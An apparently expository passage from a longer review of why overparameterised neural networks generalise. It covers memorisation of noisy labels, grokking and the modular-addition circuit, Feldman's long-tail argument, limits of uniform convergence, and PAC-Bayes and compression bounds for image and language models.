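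Larsson suggests why SGD might move towards solutions surrounded by a large volume of nearly optimal settings. Suppose the loss is w₁²·w₂² and training has reached w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, where the loss is zero. Noise keeps moving w₂ away from zero, and whenever w₂ is not zero, reducing w₁ lowers the loss. On average w₁ drifts towards zero at a rate of about 1/w₁, so it moves ten times faster at 0.1 than at 1. The parameters end up trapped at the origin, where the volume of nearly optimal settings is greatest.

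For more general losses, Larsson derives a similar drift towards increasingly singular solutions but doesn't prove that training converges to it. The analysis assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which isn't true of SGD, and it requires a smoothness condition that ReLU networks don't meet. It also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's λ/n depends on the expected loss on new data. A drift towards singular solutions of the training loss therefore doesn't by itself guarantee better predictions.

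## How can one network both memorise and generalise?

A large network can learn the rule behind most of its training labels and also memorise the labels that don't follow it. Researchers have studied how this happens by recording which examples networks learn first, and by analysing how small networks trained on arithmetic work internally. For some kinds of data, memorising single examples may even be the best way to predict new ones.

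### Shared patterns before noise

Networks trained on images with partly random labels tend to learn the real pattern first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after randomising 20% to 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. As it fell, the share of held-out images whose predicted class could be changed by a tiny change to the pixels rose sharply, so fitting the noise took a more complex function.

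If a network stored each example separately, all examples would be about equally hard to learn. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on MNIST for a single epoch from 100 starting points, and found that many digits were classified correctly nearly every time or incorrectly nearly every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would predict. They also found that well-tuned dropout could limit how many random CIFAR-10 labels a network fitted without lowering its accuracy when it was trained on the real labels.

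Networks learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions because of how gradients add up. Suppose 100 training photographs show frogs, and 20 of them have random wrong labels. Strengthening the link between frog-like features and the label "frog" lowers the loss on the 80 correctly labelled photographs, so their gradients agree on that change. The 20 wrong labels name various other classes, so their gradients partly cancel, as *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains. Memorising a wrong label takes a change that suits only that photograph. Deep linear networks, which fit strong patterns before weak ones, also memorise noise late in training, according to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*.

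Once the network has learned the pattern, further training mostly fits the wrong labels. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the score for an example's label has size one minus the probability that the network gives that label. Suppose the network gives each of the 80 correct labels a probability of 0.99 and each of the 20 wrong labels a probability of 0.01. The correct labels then contribute a total of 0.8, and the wrong labels contribute 19.8.

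### Grokking

On some tasks, networks memorise first and find the rule much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 50 + 60 is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and has to learn from the examples how the numbers are related.

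In one run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of all the division problems modulo 97. It got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. They called this late improvement grokking.

The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the networks to learn the rule. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose more closely together. The delay grew quickly with less data. On a task that involved combining permutations, cutting the training data by 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. For a few operations, including x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

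### The circuit behind modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the angle 2πka/113. It then combines the angles of a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted version of

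Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At frequency 14, for example, the cosine for an answer that is wrong by 8 is still 0.998, but at frequency 35 it is −0.99. With equal weights, the five cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for this wrong one.

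To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit that computed the general rule during training, and found that it existed alongside the memorised answers for thousands of epochs. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. From then until about epoch 9,400, the circuit grew and the network relied on it more and on the memorised answers less, but the test loss stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

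### Does weight decay favour the rule?

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other regulariser. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Larger output scores reduce the cross-entropy loss, but they usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore shifts towards whichever circuit produces large scores with the smallest weights.

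Memorising one more example takes extra weight, whereas a circuit that computes the rule already handles it. Suppose each memorised example adds 1 unit of squared weight and the rule needs 1,000 units however many examples there are. Memorising then takes less squared weight than the rule when there are fewer than 1,000 examples, and more when there are over 1,000. Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises, and Varma and colleagues leave open why it does.

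Their account predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned. They took networks that could add modulo 113 perfectly and kept training them on only a small part of the data. Below a certain amount of data, test accuracy fell almost to zero. This threshold didn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which fits the account, because the strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. In another experiment, they trained 200 new networks on slightly more data than the threshold, and at least six ended with partial accuracy, including one that settled at 83%.

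Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the network in Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but more slowly than weight decay does.

### From fixed features to learned ones

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation. Early in training, a network can behave like a kernel machine, fitting the data with the features its random starting weights provide. If those features suit the task poorly, the network predicts new examples badly. Later its features change, and it finds a solution that generalises.

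"Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics" demonstrated grokking in two-layer networks trained by plain gradient descent with no weight decay. The weights grew during training, so a preference for small weights could not have caused the late improvement on test data. The experiments also multiplied the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly change at first. Raising α lengthened the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, and lowering it removed grokking. Adjusting α also removed grokking from the transformer task that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

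The amount of data matters in this account too. In one task, the target is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A kernel machine with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, while a network that adapts its features needs about D. With 100 inputs, those amounts are roughly 10,000 and 100 examples, and grokking is possible between them.

Weight decay and changing features may be parts of one process. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay as something that can trigger or speed up the change in features. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, show how. Weight decay of strength λ stops a network from matching its targets exactly, even after it classifies every training example correctly. If the kernel is fixed, the share of the target left unfitted along a direction with eigenvalue Λ is

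Lλ/(Λ + Lλ)

where L is the number of layers, for simple ReLU networks without constant terms. With two layers and λ = 0.01, the share is about 2% when Λ is 1 and 67% when Λ is 0.01. The largest remaining errors are thus in the directions that the current features represent worst, and under further assumptions these errors make the features grow in those directions. The theory predicts that the delay shrinks in proportion to the learning rate times the weight decay, and a grid of 7,560 trained networks agreed. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models can show the same timing, so this test alone doesn't establish that features must change.

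Other models can grok without changing their features. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in Gaussian processes and linear regression. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model with one weak but perfectly reliable feature and many irrelevant ones. The model quickly fits most training labels through chance correlations with the irrelevant features, and learns the reliable one slowly because its signal is weak. It can grok without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents it from reaching high test accuracy. But when the irrelevant features outnumber the training examples, the model can use them to fit every label, and its test accuracy ends at chance. This toy model therefore explains why generalisation can be delayed, but not why overparameterised networks generalise.

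In all these cases, the solution that generalises takes longer to learn than one that merely fits the training data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. On MNIST, they induced it by starting from unusually large weights. A long delay therefore depends on particular training conditions, and most networks trained on images show no such delay.

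### A rule hidden under noise

In modular arithmetic, a network can also learn a rule and memorise wrong labels in the same run. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to add modulo 113 on 80% of all pairs, with random labels for a tenth of them. With no weight decay, the network fitted every training label but got almost no new pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it fitted nearly all the labels, including the random ones, and also got nearly all new pairs right. This is an unusually clear case of benign overfitting. At 0.0005, the network learned the rule without fitting the random labels, and at 0.001 training failed.

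In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (May 2026), Liu and Lu trained similar networks with up to 80% of the labels wrong. These networks memorised the wrong labels and often predicted new pairs badly, yet they had learned the rule. Liu and Lu split each hidden unit's weights into frequencies and kept only the strongest one. The filtered network's test accuracy was nearly perfect even with 80% of the labels wrong. The discarded frequencies held most of the memorised noise. In the full network, fitting the wrong labels had kept the rule from showing in the output.

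Even such heavy noise left some of the rule intact. Each wrong label was chosen at random from 112 numbers, so any particular wrong answer accounted for about 0.7% of the labels, while the right answer accounted for 20%.

The filter assumes that the rule is periodic, but there is evidence that it did not create the structure itself. In a circuit that adds by rotation, the phases of the waves for a and b should add up to the phase of the wave for the answer. The trained units roughly satisfied this relation, which the filter does not impose.

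The rule and the noise didn't occupy separate units. Liu and Lu tried keeping only the units that contributed most to generalisation, which helped far less than filtering frequencies. Filtering worked less well in a transformer, where it reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

### Why the noise sometimes comes first

Liu and Lu also found that, in the first epochs, the networks memorised the wrong labels faster than they learned the correct ones. This held for several optimisers and was clearest when few labels were wrong. This finding appears to contradict Arpit and colleagues, and the experiment by Kubo and colleagues in which a large network learned the correctly labelled images long before the mislabelled ones.

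Wang and colleagues traced the cause to the task. Among addition problems whose first number is 5, each second number gives a different answer, so no two correctly labelled problems share a label. But a random label can match another label in the group, and when two problems share both a number and a label, learning one helps with the other. If the training set contains the whole table modulo 113 and a tenth of the labels are random, a randomly labelled problem has on average about 2 such partners, and a correctly labelled one has about 0.2.

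Photographs are different, because two pictures of frogs usually share both visible features and a label. Both results could therefore follow from the same principle, that networks first learn the examples whose gradients reinforce each other. These are mostly the correctly labelled examples in photographs, but more often the noisy ones at the very start of training on modular addition, because the features that would reveal the rule have not yet formed.

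Liu and Lu suggest batch size as a further difference. They trained on the full batch, so every step pushed the network towards the same wrong labels. With small batches, each step contains different wrong labels, and a change that helps to memorise one batch's labels rarely helps with the next. Liu and Lu's finding also concerns the first epochs, while Arpit and colleagues followed networks until they had fitted the noise.

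As evidence that the effect extends to images, Liu and Lu trained a network on MNIST with 5% of the labels wrong. After one full-batch epoch, it matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones. An epoch later, the figures were 6.47% and 46.29%. But the first result could occur without any memorisation. A network that gives the true digit 2.86% of the time gives one of the other nine digits 97.14% of the time. If the wrong labels were chosen at random from those nine, it would match about 10.8% of them by chance. The evidence that networks memorise noise first is therefore good for modular arithmetic but weak for images.

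### When memorising helps

The memorised labels in all these experiments were noise, but in ordinary data an unusual example may be correctly labelled and the only one of its kind in the training set. Vitaly Feldman (2020) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner must memorise such examples to reach the best possible accuracy when the data have a long tail, meaning that many rare subgroups together make up a sizeable share.

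Suppose half of all photographs come from a few common subgroups and the other half from 1,000 rare ones, each making up 0.05% of the total. Each photograph has one of two equally common labels, and knowing one rare subgroup's label doesn't help predict another's. In a training set of 1,000 photographs, about 606 of the rare subgroups don't appear at all, 303 appear once and 90 appear more often.

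The 303 subgroups that appear once make up about 15% of new photographs. A learner that ignores single examples has to guess the labels of those photographs and gets half of them wrong, which adds 7.6 percentage points to its test error. A learner that memorises each single example, and gives the same label to new photographs that closely resemble it, avoids those errors. Both learners must guess for the 606 missing subgroups, which adds another 15 points to each one's test error.

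Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation. The extra test error from failing to fit examples that are the only one of their subgroup is at least

τ × (number of such examples the model gets wrong)

where τ is the average share of the data that a subgroup makes up, given that it appears exactly once in the training set. In the example, τ is 0.05% and the learner that guesses gets about 152 single examples wrong, which again gives 7.6 points.

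Memorising helps even when some labels are wrong. If a tenth of the single examples are mislabelled, copying their labels loses about 1.5 points, still far less than 7.6. The learner can't distinguish a mislabelled photograph or a one-off oddity from the only example of a useful subgroup, so it does best by memorising them all.

The benefit depends on how rare the subgroups are. If a million subgroups shared the same half of the data, nearly every subgroup in the training set would appear only once, but memorising them all would reduce test error by only about 0.01 points, because new photographs would almost never come from those subgroups. The argument also assumes that a rare subgroup's label is hard to infer from the other subgroups. A network with better features might need to memorise less.

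### Measuring what networks memorise

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) tested the argument in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They define how strongly a training procedure memorises an example as

P(network gives its label, if trained with it) − P(network gives its label, if trained without it)

If networks label a photograph correctly 100% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% of the time when it isn't, the photograph's score is 0.8. A typical photograph of a common object scores close to zero, because networks can predict its label from the other pictures.

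Retraining many networks without each example in turn would take far too long. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For any given example, about 700 of every 1,000 networks had seen it and 300 had not, so the same networks could be used to estimate the effect of leaving out each example.

They then trained new networks without the high-scoring examples. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number of examples at random. They also looked for pairs of a training image and a test image where training on the first made networks much more likely to classify the second correctly. Most of the test images in these pairs depended on a single training image, which usually looked very similar, as the long-tail argument predicts. But a high score doesn't show that an example is useful, since mislabelled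 images score highly too.

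## Can a theorem guarantee that a large network generalises?

The random-label experiments ruled out useful bounds that ignore the labels, but not bounds calculated from the trained network itself. Theorists have proved many bounds of this second kind since 2017, and some guarantee much lower error than guessing.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) points out that even the best bounds still give significantly weaker guarantees than an ordinary test on held-out data. If a network gets 4.3% of 10,000 new images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with 95% confidence, that its true error is at most about 5.5%. That test is enough for anyone who only wants to know the error, but a theorem is useful if it identifies the property of the trained network that keeps the error low.

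### Margins and spectral norms

A network's margin on an example is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A wide margin suggests that small changes to the weights wouldn't alter the prediction. But doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so a margin is informative only relative to how strongly the network amplifies its inputs.

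Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measure this amplification with spectral norms. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. In a ReLU network, the product of these norms limits how far the output can move when the input moves a given distance. Their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every network and every margin γ at once,

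test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖·R/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the n training inputs, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. R is the spectral complexity,

R = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) × ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i and bᵢ measures how far its weights are from a reference matrix chosen in advance, usually zero. The product appears because the proof approximates each layer by one from a finite list, and later layers can amplify the error of each approximation. The size of the network enters only through logarithms and through the norms. If R and γ stay fixed, the bound shrinks as 1/√n.

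Doubling all the weights in a ten-layer ReLU network without constant terms multiplies both R and every margin by 1,024, so R/γ stays the same. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves R unchanged, even though the same rescaling makes simple measures of flatness unreliable.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by R‖X‖/n they were clearly smaller for random labels. The weights kept growing during training, while the normalised margins settled. By this measure, MNIST was also much easier than CIFAR-10. Less convincingly, CIFAR-100 came out about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although networks can learn a good deal from the real CIFAR-100 labels and nothing useful from random ones.

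### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound that explains generalisation should shrink as the training set grows, because the real error does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether bounds do this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, using MNIST and fully connected networks of five layers, 1,024 units wide. They varied the number of training images, m, and trained each network until it classified 99% of them correctly with a margin of at least 10.

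Test error fell as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as m^0.4. As a result, the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error would fall by about 70%, while the bounds would become at least 6.6 times larger. Older bounds based on the number of parameters are enormous, but they shrink as 1/√m.

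Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds still grew with the training set size m when they chose a larger γ. The distance from the starting weights also grew when they trained with squared error. Measuring distances from a better central point wouldn't help, because networks trained on two separate samples from the same starting weights also ended further apart as m grew. They trained these networks on batches of a single image, and the bounds were better with larger batches.

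*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also considers whether the networks' scores might be higher just around the training images, leaving the boundary between classes simple. It reports no strong evidence for this and attributes the weakness of the bounds to uniform convergence itself.

Noisy labels set a separate limit. A network that fits them exactly has zero training error, so if the best possible test error is 10%, the gap between the two is at least 0.1. Any two-sided bound on the gap must also be at least 0.1, which means that in a bound of the form √(c/n), the complexity c must be at least 0.01n. The next two examples have no label noise, so noise can't be the whole problem.

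### A good classifier without a useful uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter built a linear classifier that predicts almost perfectly but has no useful uniform-convergence bound. Each input has a signal block and a noise block. The signal block is 2y·u, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise block holds D independent Gaussian numbers, where D is much larger than m. Each number has variance 32/D, so the block's squared length is about 32.

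The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step, which adds y times the input for each example. The signal weights become 2m·u, and the noise weights become the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The table shows what each block of weights contributes to y times the output, which is positive when the prediction is correct.

| Input | Signal block | Noise block | Total |
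|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The weights contain a copy of each training example's noise but not of a new example's, so a new example's noise adds a random amount to the classifier's output, with a standard deviation of about 32√(m/D). If D is 1,000 times m, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier gets only about one new example in 25,000 wrong. Yet the same classifier gets every training example wrong if we reverse the sign of their noise.

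The reversed training set is just as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound can leave out a small share of unlucky training sets, but it must hold for every remaining set paired with every model in the class. Suppose we leave out 10% of the possible sets. At most another 10% lose their reversed partner, so at least 80% remain with their partner. A classifier trained on one of these sets has an error of 100% on the reversed set, while its true error is almost zero. The bound must cover this gap, so it must be close to 1.

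This argument works even if the class of models contains only the classifiers that training actually produces, all of which have tiny test error. The natural response to the random-label experiments was to count only the functions that training can reach, but in this case even the strictest version of that approach fails.

A neural network behaved in the same way on data with no separate noise block. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between about 4,000 and 65,000 points, and its test error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of training points. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. This new set has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it, even when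 trained on about 60,000 points. The boundary between the classes usually lay between the spheres around random points, but around each training point it had bent far enough to put the nearest point on the other sphere in the training point's class.

They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small distortions near the training data. A benign overfit similarly combines a simple part with a spiky part, but here the distortions form without any wrong labels.

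The proof rules out two-sided uniform convergence as an explanation in these examples. It doesn't show that every real network is like them, and it doesn't cover training with weight decay or other explicit regularisation. It also might not apply to a truly one-sided bound, which would limit only how far test error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques don't readily provide such a bound, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds, described next, are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

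In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a simpler classifier that predicts well and has a useful bound, but uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that successful bounds on compressed or randomised networks may work by removing similar distortions.

### Weighting models by a prior

The finite-class bound divides its tolerated failure probability δ equally among all the models. We can instead give each model h a share P(h)·δ, where P is a prior, a set of weights that add up to at most 1 and that we fix before seeing the data. By the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, the chance that the test error of h exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to P(h)·δ gives, for all models at once,

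test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

A model with a large prior weight gets a tight bound, however many other models there are. One way to choose the weights is to fix a compression scheme and give more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If the compressed model takes C bits, the bound becomes

test error ≤ training error + √( (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

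where the term 2·ln C pays for marking where the description ends. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a model compressed to 8,000 bits has at most 0.24 added to its training error. The small Inception network's 1,649,402 parameters, stored without compression at 32 bits each, add about 19, which is vacuous.

This bound passes the test that the classical ones failed. A random label from ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. A network that fits them all contains that information, and no coding scheme fixed in advance can compress typical random labels much. The bound then adds about 1.07 to the training error, which makes it vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that fits true labels may be far more compressible, because true labels follow patterns.

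PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single model to a whole distribution Q of models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a standard form:

average test error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

The averages are over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over the same draws, and it is small when Q is spread widely over settings that the prior P favours. If a network lies in a flat region of the loss, Q can spread out without raising the training error. The bound therefore turns the old description-length argument for flat minima into a guarantee.

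### The first useful numbers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were the first to compute a non-vacuous generalisation bound for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They found that the best norm-based bounds of the time were vacuous on real trained networks. They therefore trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, surrounded each solution with a cloud of random weight settings, and adjusted the cloud's centre and width to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so the bound penalised only movement away from them.

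For a network with about 471,000 parameters, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144. The formula above would give a bound of about 24%, and the paper's tighter version gives 16.1%. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. With random labels, KL(Q‖P) rose to about 201,000 and the bound was vacuous.

These bounds apply to a network that draws new weights from a probability distribution for every prediction. Its measured error was about 3%, while the original networks had test errors of 1.3% to 1.8%.

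Lotfi and colleagues reduced the bounds further by compressing networks more heavily. They write the D weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + P·w

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P here is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of only d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Training adjusts only w, then rounds its entries to a few learned values and encodes the common values in fewer bits. Anyone with the same random seed can rebuild θ₀ and P, so only w and its code count towards the compressed size. Their best MNIST network took up just 0.38 kilobytes.

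The table gives their bounds on test error with two kinds of prior.

| Data | Prior fixed before seeing the data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The 16.6% error bound for CIFAR-10 is lower than the 58.2% bound, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that it explains less. To get it, they trained a network on part of the training set and centred the prior on the result. Nearly all the learning took place before the bound applied, and the final network barely differed from that centre, so the bound amounts to testing a trained network on data it hasn't seen. The 58.2% bound covers all of the learning and is still below the 90% error of random guessing.

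These weaker bounds mostly agree with how networks generalise in practice. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%. Convolutional networks compressed better than fully connected ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but worse once the pixels were shuffled. Training on the full batch gave almost the same bound as SGD on CIFAR-10 (75.3% and 74.7% for a ResNet-18), which agrees with the evidence that random batches aren't essential. However, the bounds are better for networks with fewer parameters, while in practice larger networks tend to generalise better.

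### Bounds for language models

Text makes the problem harder because neighbouring words aren't independent. If each document counts as one example, a language model has hundreds of times more parameters than examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier bounds of this type required compressing models more than 100-fold, which severely degraded their performance.

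They count tokens instead. For each position in the training text, they keep the preceding text fixed and ask what the model's loss would be, on average, if only the next token were drawn again. The bound has the form

loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + S·√C + √(2C) + rounding cost

where V is the number of possible tokens, S measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and C is roughly ln 2 times the number of bits stored per training token. In a typical case, the model has 20 training tokens per parameter and stores each parameter in 3 bits, so C is about 0.1. The extra terms then add about 1.8 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) to a training loss of about 2. Guessing among 50,000 tokens gives about 11, so the bound is far from vacuous.

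Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models, storing each parameter in 4 bits. As the models and their training data grew in proportion, the variation in the loss and the increase in loss from rounding both fell, so the bound improved. The terms C·ln V and √(2C) make up most of the bound, and they didn't shrink. The guarantee covers a rounded and slightly smoothed version of each model. It applies to predictions of the next token after passages from the training text, not to complete new documents.

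Other bounds for language models are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of features active inside a model rather than the number of parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, barely below the 15.62 bits for random guessing, while the measured loss is 7.37 bits. With a smaller calibration sample, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing and therefore vacuous.

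### The compressed model and the model in use

A compressed network may predict differently from the original, so a bound on its error must be adjusted before it applies to the original. The simplest adjustment is to add the rate at which the two disagree. If the compressed network errs on at most 10% of new inputs, and the original disagrees with it on at most 5%, the original errs on at most 15%. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use this idea to bound the error of any trained network by comparing it with a simpler model. For a ResNet-18 with 5.8% test error on CIFAR-10, their bound is 17.4%.

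Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use a nearest-neighbour rule as the stand-in. They divide the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. On the fifth, they measure how often the rule, applied to the network's last hidden layer, gives the wrong label, and how often it disagrees with the network. On unlabelled inputs, they measure how often this network disagrees with the final one, which is trained on all the data. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With an allowance for sampling error, these rates give a bound of 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the bound is 44.6% and the test error is 19.4%.

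These bounds cover the network in use, but they depend on testing with data held back from training. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their proof belongs to this hold-out tradition. The objection to priors trained on part of the data therefore applies here too, because the calculation uses low error on unseen examples as an input and doesn't explain why that error is low.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, try to bound the gap of the original network from its internal features. Their bounds are pointwise, meaning that each trained network has its own measure of complexity. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the gap is at most

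√( (1/n) · Σ (d_l + d_{l−1}) · r_{l−1} )

where the sum is over the layers, d_l is the width of layer l, and r_{l−1} is the effective dimension of the features entering it, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If its input features vary in only five directions, it contributes 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 to the sum. Even then, with 50,000 examples, this one layer gives about 0.45 before the constants.

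Li and Xu report that effective dimension falls during training and that their measure of total complexity falls as networks grow, a trend that compression bounds do not reproduce. But the bound they prove without further conditions depends partly on the unknown data distribution. The version that can be computed from the training set needs an extra condition on the features, and they describe verifying that condition as an open problem.

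### Do the measures track real test error?

Every bound contains a measure of complexity, which might be informative even if the bound is loose. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings. Some measures were promising, but others failed surprisingly. According to Bazinet and colleagues, measures based on norms were sometimes higher for networks that generalised better, the opposite of what a complexity measure should show.

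*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that averages over many networks hide such failures. It tests 24 of these measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in many environments, each with its own set of experimental conditions. Every measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the environments for SVHN alone, but none was robust across both data sets.

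Even a consistent correlation wouldn't show that a measure explains generalisation. As with flatness, a training setting such as the learning rate may change both the measure and the test error. A measure can also track test error because calculating it involves testing the network on unseen data.

Even a tight bound may not explain why a network generalises. *Position* (2025) examines the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues and finds that their complexity term hardly changes as the training set grows. The compressed networks can also have a large training error when the originals have almost none, so the bound may reflect the quality of the compression more than what makes the original network generalise.

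Deliberately changing a property tests its role in generalisation better than correlation does. Göring and colleagues added a penalty that pushed apart the internal representations of images from the same class. Fully connected networks trained this way on SVHN still fitted almost all their training labels, but their test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. This suggests that grouping similar images inside the network matters for generalisation, although such a strong penalty may also disturb other things. Göring and colleagues leave open how SGD forms those groups in ordinary training.

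## Is a preference for simple solutions a full explanation?

Many of the explanations so far rely on what researchers describe as a preference for simple solutions. Gradient descent favours small weights or low rank, random parameters usually produce functions that compress well, and flat regions of the loss take fewer bits to describe. Such a preference improves predictions only if the simple solutions are also the accurate ones, which needs a separate argument.

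### A flexible model with a soft preference

Wilson argues that there was never a paradox, writing that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The traditional way to avoid overfitting is to restrict the model, for instance to polynomials of low degree. Wilson recommends a soft inductive bias instead. The model can represent almost any function, but it prefers some functions to others that fit equally well. The main example is a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, trained to minimise

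error on the training data + Σ 2^j · w_j²

A coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it multiplies x, and 1,024 if it multiplies x¹⁰. The model therefore uses high powers only where low ones can't fit the data.

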